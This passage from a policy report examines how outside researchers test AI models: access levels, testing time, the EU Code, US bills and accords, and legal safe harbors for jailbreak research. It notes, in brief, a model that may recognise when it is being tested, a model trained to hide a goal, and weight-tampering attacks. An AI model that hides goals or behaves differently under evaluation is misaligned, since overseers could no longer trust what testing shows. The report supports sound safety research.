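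The case for Level 3 is based on experiments with models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. These methods would probably work on closed models too, but nobody has shown how much they would add to a test of Claude or GPT.

Deeper access also carries more risk. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues respond that evaluators can use many of these tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices on accounts that expire. They think companies can provide Level 2 access today and suggest it for releases of significantly more capable models. Level 1 might be enough for minor updates, and Level 3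 might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

### How much time evaluators get

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Elsewhere, their paper rounds this to one week and gives the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4. Their lowest access level calls for at least 20 business days, about four times as long.

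With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on basic prompting and existing benchmarks. They rarely have time to design new tests, build software that lets the model work as an agent or rerun a test that broke. This matters when a result needs a follow-up test. For example, Apollo found low rates of deception in Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. To check, an evaluator would want to rerun the tests with more realistic scenarios, which is hard to do in a few days.

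Short testing windows limit evaluators more as agents take on longer tasks. If one run takes a day and each test depends on the result of the last, a five-day window allows five rounds. The evaluator can start a hundred runs at once to get a larger sample from each test, but this doesn't give her more chances to improve the test.

Longer windows take up more of developers' staff time and sometimes delay the release. Developers may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, in which case evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public gets. More access can partly make up for a short window, since token probabilities give precise estimates from fewer samples. Fuller information about the model can also help evaluators interpret their results faster, though long documents are less useful when there is little time to read them. Charnock and colleagues also doubt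 that one kind of access can fully replace another, since an evaluator with the complete training data but only black-box access might still miss a backdoor.

An independent tester, by contrast, can spend six months on a released model if the developer doesn't retire it, but people are using the model while she works.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. The chapter on safety and security applies to models that could pose "systemic risks", mainly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

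Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches properly and finds nobody suitable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets, but not a licence.

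Under the Code, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but only the time is specified, at least 20 business days for most tests. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. They acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently. They infer that companies must offer black-box access because leading companies already do. Tying the minimum to best practice in this way means that an industry that offers little access can keep the minimum low.

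After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the models' reasoning where it is available. Each signatory must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. This free access is more generous than the credits OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

The Code also protects these evaluators from legal or technical retaliation by signatories for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing people's data, endangering the public or using their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's general disclosure policy sets no such limit.

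A researcher with no accreditation can gain a lot from the Code, but only if a company selects her and her subject is a systemic risk. An expert on cyberattacks has a reasonable chance of meeting both conditions. The university group studying medical advice would probably not qualify for the access or the protection, because the Code's definition of systemic risk doesn't cover errors such as a chatbot misjudging a child's fever.

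### The White House deadline

The American government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order allows the government 30 days for each review, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

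The public can't see how these reviews work. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Without it, outside testers can't tell which risks the government leaves untested.

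On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
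- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports

On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines, which the accord had not included. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will put technical controls in place, and by January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

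That leaves four weeks to hire an auditor, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditor to finish. The pledges are also voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, so a company that misses the deadline risks little beyond bad publicity.

Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, so it presumably pays the auditor too. The accord calls for auditors to be independent but doesn't appoint anyone to check that they are. The public may learn a good deal about a company's controls if it hires METR, but a company that hires a consultancy with no experience of testing models can still say that it met the deadline. The accord does nothing for researchers whom no company hires, and it leaves the terms of service unchanged.

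### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give outside testing a legal basis. All three would have a Commerce Department regulator set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ mainly in who does the testing.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it sorts the richest of them into two tiers.

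| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit by a competent third party | Assessment by a licensed verifier |

The annual audit checks only whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor needs no licence but must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer may pay the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other.

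The licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's conduct reduce catastrophic risk enough. An applicant for a licence must submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology, and must show that it is independent of the AI industry. A university laboratory funded largely by OpenAI might struggle to show this independence. Verifiers must also report their funding sources.

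The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but it may also make them reluctant to take on the developers that most need checking.

Unlicensed researchers could take part as subcontractors, whom an applicant for a licence may propose. A small group with a rare skill, such as testing models in Yoruba, could do part of an assessment this way. The verifier would choose the group and vouch for its qualifications, and the group couldn't choose its own research question.

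The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. The definition would not cover a chatbot whose bad advice hurt 5,000 patients in separate incidents.

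Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte isn't formally on the new version. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have barred states from passing new laws on third-party auditing, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could still require more outside testing than Congress does.

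Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing under this bill too. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills but don't say who would pay the verifiers or mention any role for researchers outside the verifying organisations.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. The bill would probably shift the cost of testing to taxpayers, though *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't discuss payment or independent researchers. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027,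 little would change before the middle of 2028.

None of the bills is close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in committee, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Licensed verifiers or open testing

Supporters of licensing make a strong case that it allows deeper testing. A sensible developer would not give a helpful-only model to a stranger, but the tests that matter most for weapons or loss of control need one, preferably before release. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, likes that the act draws on specialists' expertise instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes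 independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods because the government can revoke their licences.

Competition could also lower standards. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient firm may win more business than a careful one, and because there are only a handful of very large developers, no firm can easily afford to lose one as a client. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, which would benefit from a larger market for audits, although the paper calls for tight controls on that market.

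Paying evaluators from public funds would remove commercial but not political pressure. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under the SAFE AI Act, an administration friendly to the industry could influence the evaluators without changing the law.

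If Congress required thorough reviews next year, a few organisations would have to do nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues say the supply of auditors has to grow rapidly, and they worry that audits could turn into box-ticking. They rank audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence each justifies, and put the best current practice at level 1. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

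The worry that everyone else would stay restricted is partly that the bills would leave the existing bans on jailbreaking in place. The bills wouldn't forbid anyone to test a model, and there is no evidence so far that audits have led a company to tighten its rules for outsiders. But a company with a certified auditor could more easily tell the public that further testing is unnecessary. That claim would be hard to accept for subjects the auditors don't cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include risks such as self-harm and false medical information, while the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would assess only catastrophic risks.

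Licensing would also work better alongside independent testing. A regulator can revoke a verifier's licence only after learning that the verifier approved an unsafe model. The developer has little reason to disclose this, and the verifier has even less. Someone with an ordinary account and no contract with either may be the first person willing to report it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research alongside accreditation for auditors.

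## Legal and technical safe harbors

A developer can stop a tester who uses an ordinary account by suing her or closing her account. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise in advance to do neither, by offering a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account loss.

The proposal came with an open letter to companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. More than 300 people soon signed it, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. The signatories, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), wanted a legal safe harbor to "indemnify" good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. They also wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, which would protect rule-abiding work from suspensions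 and keep companies from choosing their own evaluators.

The proposal's model clauses would stop a company from suing a researcher. They wouldn't require the company to indemnify her, which usually means covering her losses, so it wouldn't have to pay her lawyer if someone else sued her.

### The legal promise

Under the main clause, the company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The word "threaten" matters because a lawyer's letter can be enough to stop a student who can't afford to answer it. The company also makes four narrower promises:

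- It won't claim that the researcher broke section 1201, the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms of use and usage policies that would forbid the research, but only for that research.
- If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, it will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

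For the 5,000-prompt jailbreak benchmark, the waiver of the terms would make the most difference, because without it the university group would clearly be breaking its contract. A claim under either statute would already be doubtful.

Software companies already make similar promises. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, treats research under its bug bounty as authorized under both federal laws and California's computer-crime statute. It also promises not to notify the police about good-faith violations of its policy. Longpre and colleagues' draft has no such promise, and it would be worth adding one.

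The draft's main change is to protect research on any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm, as well as research on security flaws. However, its opening promise covers "good faith research", while the clause on computer crime covers only "your security research". A company that adopts the text should use the wider phrase in both places, or a lawyer could argue that a bias study was never authorized.

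In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. If they come across such data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

### The technical promise

The promise about accounts is looser, because the company would only make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts for good-faith research. It would run an access program with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had penalised wrongly. It would also agree not to limit research because it goes against the company's interests, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ban on consumers causing it reputational harm.

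A summary by the proposal's lead authors lists rate limits among the technical obstacles to research, but the draft clauses deal mainly with penalties on accounts. Anthropic could keep a promise not to penalise a tester's account while its classifiers diverted 30% of the tester's prompts from Claude Fable to a weaker model. A tester who needs Fable's own answers would still need a version with fewer safeguards.

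### Who decides what counts as good faith

When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta and Anthropic both promised not to sue security researchers but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Anthropic has used the same words in bug bounty rules posted on HackerOne. Longpre and colleagues say that removing this discretion is the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

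The company would be judging someone whose findings may drive away customers. Even if it always judged fairly, the researcher couldn't be sure of that before starting, when she has to decide whether to take the risk. A promise that the company can cancel after seeing the results gives the least protection to researchers whose findings embarrass it most.

Anthropic softens the rule by saying it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its policy. But its disclosure policy was plainly written for people looking for a single security hole. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One leaked record is enough to prove a leak, but a group measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice needs thousands more attempts after the first failure. A company that disliked the study could call all of those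 attempts unnecessary.

HackerOne advises companies not to decide the question alone, but to try to agree with the researcher and, if that fails, to look to best practices and standards. This is better than sole discretion, but it leaves open who decides if the two sides also disagree about the standards. A court would have the final say on the legal promise, and the researcher would have to justify her actions there. An independent panel would be cheaper and faster. It would need the company's logs as well as the researcher's, because the company may have evidence that the account was doing something else between test runs.

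### Vetting before the study

Longpre and colleagues suggest that one way to run the technical safe harbor is to let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in advance.

Suppose a doctoral student wants to run the jailbreak benchmark, and her university has an agreement with the developer. She submits her protocol to the university, which checks who she is, what she plans to send and how she will store harmful answers. If the university approves, it lets her use an API key that the developer can trace to the university. The developer's classifiers still flag her prompts, but its staff can call the university before closing any account. If she uses the key to write malware, the university is responsible.

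In social media research, the University of Michigan has already acted as the trusted intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. For AI, Longpre and colleagues want the US National AI Research Resource to help choose the partners, which would include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

The developer no longer has to approve the student's study, but it does have to accept her university as a partner. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could sign up only a few partners or leave out their critics. If every laboratory could lose access because of one student's misuse, university reviewers may also reject the riskiest studies, including some of the most needed.

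### Review after a suspension

The other way is to let researchers start without approval and have an independent reviewer examine any suspension. Longpre and colleagues sketch such a process, but they still ask researchers to register their plans first so that the reviewer has something to check.

Suppose the same student is at a university with no agreement. Before her first request, she files a form with her name, API key, proof of affiliation, fellow investigators, research focus and timeline. She also lists the sensitive topics she will cover, weapons and malware. Ten days later, software flags her account, and the developer's staff look for a form. They could suspend her if she hadn't filed one. Because she did, they check whether she belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the flagged prompts match her plan, and whether there is any sign that she broke the disclosure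 rules.

Her prompts don't quite match, because she forgot to list the benchmark's requests about self-harm. The developer suspends the account and tells her supervisor why. She appeals, ideally to an independent reviewer, who can ask her department whether it supports the work. Longpre and colleagues suggest a time limit of about 30 days. The reviewer finds that she made an honest mistake, and the developer restores the account.

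By then she may have lost a month, and the developer may have updated the model. This could have happened even with a perfect form, because the sketch lets a company that still has concerns suspend an account that passes all three checks. This version of the technical safe harbor therefore does more to guarantee a fair hearing than an uninterrupted study, but it would still be a big improvement on appeals with no deadline and no stated reasons.

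It would help people outside institutions much less. The paper lists no institution for Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, so he would fail the first check unless a nonprofit agreed to vouch for him. A company could fix this by accepting a record of published tests or a reference from an established researcher instead.

### When one flaw affects several developers

The 2024 proposal mostly concerns one researcher and one company. But an attack that works on one model often works on others, and the student's benchmark is designed to find such attacks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programs that accept them, and a way to coordinate when a flaw affects many developers. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind its own safe harbor.

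Without coordination, the student could be unable to follow every company's rules. Suppose her jailbreak works on models from Google, Anthropic and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, finds that Google lets researchers choose when to publish but expects advance notice. xAI's bounty requires them to keep findings confidential until the report is closed, and Anthropic wants them to wait for written notice. If she publishes on a date that Google accepts, she may break the other two companies' rules and lose any protection that depended on following them.

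A standard report would let a researcher describe the model versions, prompts and success rates once. Every developer could then reproduce the test from the same information, and a coordinator could pass the report on and set one publication date. The coordinator would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need good security. It would also need a rule about who receives each report, because a company whose model isn't affected doesn't need to see the prompts.

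Disclosure programs would have to accept reports of failures that have no quick fix. If a model gives bad medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, the developer may need to retrain it, but doctors and parents can use a warning immediately. For such a flaw, it makes more sense to publish the failure rate early and withhold only prompts that would help an attacker.

### HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor

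On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) turned the legal half of the idea into standard wording that its customers can adopt. The wording is in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it makes three promises about AI systems that it owns or controls:

- It exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis".
- It won't sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections.
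- If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, it will on request make known that she acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

The definition of good-faith AI research covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is much broader than testing for security flaws. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use what she learns mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. Withholding findings until the company pays or copying the system to build a competing product may disqualify her.

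Most of the studies in earlier sections would fit the definition. The bias audit fits a little awkwardly because it protects job applicants, who don't use the model that scores them. But an unfair score is still an "unintended outcome", so a company would have to read the definition very narrowly to exclude the audit. Southen's work is harder to fit because he tested Midjourney to show that it copied films, which protects artists more than users.

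The statement applies only to research "reported to us while this program is active". A tester who finds a flaw will normally report it, but one who finds nothing may not think to. She should report her negative results too, because the promise may not cover her 30,000 attempts otherwise.

HackerOne's statement doesn't mention account suspensions. An exemption from the usage policy ought to mean that the company won't punish a researcher for breaking it, but the statement offers no appeal, deadline or right to reinstatement. A company could therefore adopt the statement, keep its promise not to sue and still leave a researcher locked out by an automated ban.

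HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies have to select the AI safe harbor in their settings. Once it is on, only the company's HackerOne account manager can turn it off. Adopting it adds a badge to the company's page but doesn't change which systems are open to testing. If the company lists its website but not its model, the safe harbor doesn't cover someone who tests the model.

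HackerOne's announcement did not name any AI developer that had adopted the safe harbor, and it mentioned Anthropic only in a list of customers. Anthropic claims sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith, which conflicts with HackerOne's guidance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment. OpenAI runs its public bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, but it could make the same promises there.

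The older safe harbor's record suggests that adoption could be slow. HackerOne introduced it in 2022, and by May 2026 it covered 171 of 590 programs, or 29%, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). The figure is only a rough guide, because pwnkit makes an automated hacking tool and keeps its data private. Pwnkit also found that 131 of the programs ban automated testing and only two expressly allow it. HackerOne's conduct rules make these bans binding, so anyone planning to send thousands of prompts from a script would need to check for one first.

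### What developers promise now

The leading developers treat security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, differently from harmful model behaviour, such as advice on self-harm. The entries below for Google, Meta, xAI and the last four companies come from the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Developer | Evidence from | Security flaws | Harmful model behaviour |
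|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May–June 2026 | Promise not to sue, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith; public bounty | No general promise; private bounty of up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Public bounty; legal safe harbor reported in 2024 | Bounty for some agent flaws; general jailbreaks excluded; unclear whether the 2024 promise on academic safety research still holds |
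| Google | June 2026 | Open bounty of up to $20,000; no legal promise listed | Some abuse and "rogue actions" by AI products qualify; no legal promise listed |
| Meta | June 2026 | Safe harbor for researchers who comply fully; bounty of $500 to $30,000 | Only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data |
| xAI | June 2026 | Bounty of up to about $20,000; no legal promise listed | Explicitly excluded |
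| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | June 2026 | No public bounty found | No public bounty found |

None of the entries includes a general promise to keep a good-faith tester's account open. In its 2025 policy brief, Stanford HAI said none of the seven developers in the original study offered comprehensive protection, and the table gives little reason to think the leading companies have changed much since. The entry for Meta may be too generous or too strict, because the Future of Life Institute's summary praises Meta's bounties for covering catastrophic risks, but its detailed comparison limits them to privacy and security.

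A bounty is also different from a safe harbor, because the research a company will pay for needn't be the same as the research it will tolerate. In 2023 OpenAI kept model behaviour out of its bounty because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget reported. That is a sensible reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify keeping the right to sue or ban someone who reports one.

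OpenAI and Anthropic both encourage people to report jailbreaks through dedicated channels. They could add a legal safe harbor to those channels without paying anyone or changing what their bounties cover.

### Objections to a voluntary promise

A legal safe harbor does little for attackers who claim to be researchers, which is the most common worry, because protection depends on what the person did. A thief who never reported a flaw gains nothing by calling his work "research", and the company can still close his account. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor based on later review of people's conduct wouldn't enable more misuse. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for accounts, because an attacker can do damage while his account stays open for review.

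Registration makes it easier to tell red teamers from attackers. In the earlier example of automated flags, human reviewers were left with 1,000 red teamers and 950 attackers whom they couldn't tell apart. Suppose 800 of the red teamers had registered their plans beforehand and 50 of the attackers had registered fake ones. The company could suspend the other 1,100 accounts at once and review the 850 registered ones, of which 94% would belong to real testers. If attackers learned that registration worked and 400 of them registered, that share would fall to 67%, so someone has to check registrants' affiliations.

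A few attackers would still have access for some days. That seems tolerable if they want abusive jokes, but not if they want help with a pathogen. Developers could reasonably exclude biological weapons and working malware from the technical safe harbor and require vetting for those tests. I think the objection fails for tests of bias, self-harm and medical advice.

Vetting also costs money, and Longpre and colleagues accept that a company must be able to tell researchers from attackers without notable expense. Under the registration scheme, staff need to read a form only when software flags the account. If 5,000 researchers registered each year, half were flagged and each case took an hour, the reviews would take one or two full-time staff. Advance vetting moves most of the cost to universities, which already review research on human subjects. A large developer can't plausibly claim that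 either scheme is too expensive. The cost matters more to small universities and nonprofits, which may decline to vouch for anyone because they can't supervise the work or accept responsibility for misuse.

A third objection, that a company can waive only its own claims, is valid. Longpre and colleagues say that their legal safe harbor covers civil liability but not criminal liability. It would help a little with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a prosecutor has to prove that access was unauthorized and the developer would have authorized it in writing. It would not protect a tester from prosecution if their prompts produced illegal images of children.

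Third parties' legal claims are a particular problem in tests of agents, because agents use websites and software that the developer doesn't own. HackerOne warns that its statement doesn't bind third parties, and OpenAI requires people who test its agents' connections to outside tools to obey the outside companies' terms. If a tester tricks a shopping agent into placing 500 false orders, the developer's safe harbor won't stop the shop from suing her. She can avoid most of this risk by building a dummy shop for the test.

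The last objection, that a company can withdraw its promise, can be only partly answered. HackerOne says that a safe harbor may not be removed retroactively once it applies to research. That protects finished work, but someone halfway through a six-month study could lose protection for the rest. A company could promise 90 days' notice of any change and let registered studies finish under the old rules. Anthropic did something similar when it closed an older disclosure program to new reports but continued to process those it had already received.

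Companies have retreated from voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100 in a year. The two averages are hard to compare because the scoring criteria and the list of companies changed, but some companies had stopped disclosing information that they used to publish. A safe harbor would be easier to keep than a pledge to pause, though companies would be most tempted to drop it just after a damaging study.

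A safe harbor promise may do some good even if it can be revoked. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) supported the open letter partly because voluntary programs give organisations practice in turning reports of harm into fixes.

### Writing a safe harbor into law

Legislation could address criminal liability, third-party claims and broken promises, which no company can settle alone. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (June 2024) made the case to American policymakers, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protection for security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research. Stanford HAI has since called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had asked governments in 2023 to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming".

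The simplest step would be for the Justice Department to extend its 2022 policy on security research to cover tests for bias, self-harm and other harmful behaviour. This wouldn't need Congress, but companies could still sue. Longpre and colleagues suggest such policy statements as one option, but note that guaranteeing protection from criminal liability may require a statute. The policy would need the most careful wording for tests that could produce illegal images, with limits on who may run them and what happens to the output.

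A statute could also bar civil claims over good-faith testing and make contract terms forbidding it unenforceable. Courts would then decide what counts as good faith, and a developer couldn't change the definition by editing the policy on its website. Such a law wouldn't have to license researchers. Abdo and colleagues' proposal for social media would protect anyone whose research meets its conditions, whether a hobbyist or a professor.

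Protecting researchers' accounts by law is harder, because a legislature would have to make a private company keep serving a customer it suspects of misuse, and a court might take longer to rule than the study lasts. A more modest law could require developers to give reasons for a suspension, decide a researcher's appeal within 30 days and let an independent body review the result. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories not to retaliate legally or technically against testers, but only when the company selected the testers and they are evaluating systemic risks. Extending that protection to testers the company didn't select would bring it close to what the 2024 letter asked for.

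Any such law would leave gaps in protection across borders. Longpre and colleagues wrote their clauses for the American legal system, and they expect that developers may vary their policies by country, as social media companies do. A British student testing an American model could have the developer's permission and be protected by an American statute, yet still have to worry about Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

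## Using open-weight models instead

A tester who runs a model on her own computer doesn't need a safe harbor from its developer, because there is no account to close and nobody else sees her prompts. Open-weight models are therefore better subjects than Claude or ChatGPT for some studies, though they are the wrong subjects for others.

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers want to red-team the systems millions of people use, because flaws in them can hurt people immediately. But they noted that the owners of those systems rarely give researchers the deep access to the model that rigorous work requires.

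### What a downloaded model gives a tester

The university group could run its jailbreak benchmark of 5,000 prompts on a downloaded model without asking anyone's permission. It would break no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a prosecutor would struggle to argue that the access was unauthorised, because the group owns or rents the computer. Criminal law still applies, so a test that could produce illegal images of children is as legally risky on a downloaded model as through an API.

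The model also stays the same for as long as the group keeps the file, whereas a developer can replace or withdraw a hosted model. In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) retired V4 Flash from its API and announced that from September 14 all requests for V4 Pro would go to a newer model, V4.1 Flash. A script that requested V4 Pro after that date would have received answers from V4.1 Flash. A group with its own copy of V4 Pro could have finished its study with the same model.

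Other people can repeat the work on the same open-weight model. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access to one version makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. But using the same weights doesn't guarantee exactly the same answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., 2025) reports that an open model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers. The software did its arithmetic slightly differently depending on how many requests it was processing together. Fixing that made all 1,000 answers match. A group that wants others to reproduce its transcripts should therefore publish its software and settings as well as the exact model version. This matters much less for a failure rate, because a second run of 30,000 attempts should give about the same rate even if every answer differs.

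The biggest gain is white-box access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

White-box access also helps testers estimate what a cleverer attacker might achieve. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 attacks on open models whose makers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Five attacks changed only the input, and six tampered with the weights or internal activity. Retraining undid the leading removal methods within 16 steps. The success of the tampering attacks also gave a cautious estimate of how well new input attacks would work, which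 ordinary prompting cannot provide.

A tester who runs a downloaded model also knows that any refusal comes from the model itself, because her machine has no separate safety classifier unless she installs one. Some developers publish both the finished model and the base model, the version before safety training. By comparing them, she can see whether safety training removed a behaviour or the model never had it.

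### The leading models and their licences

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. Moonshot AI's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has been available to download since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

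Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, survey the open models available two weeks before that release. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro then led the open models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Brand and Lambert praise DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its performance at a low price, and call Reflection's Beam 1.0 the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is the best open model at cybersecurity on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

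DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Reflection uses Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that let people run, modify and republish a model for almost any purpose. Moonshot writes its own. Its licence for Kimi K3, the model from which it developed K3.1 Pro, is free and allows retraining, and Moonshot AI puts its main restrictions on large businesses:

- A company that sells access to hosted models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially.
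- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition would affect a university group. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't ban jailbreaking or uninvited safety testing. K3.1 Pro has a separate licence, which the group should read before it starts. Among other developers, Meta's Llama licences list forbidden uses, while MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model leaves nonprofit and academic research free, according to BestHub.

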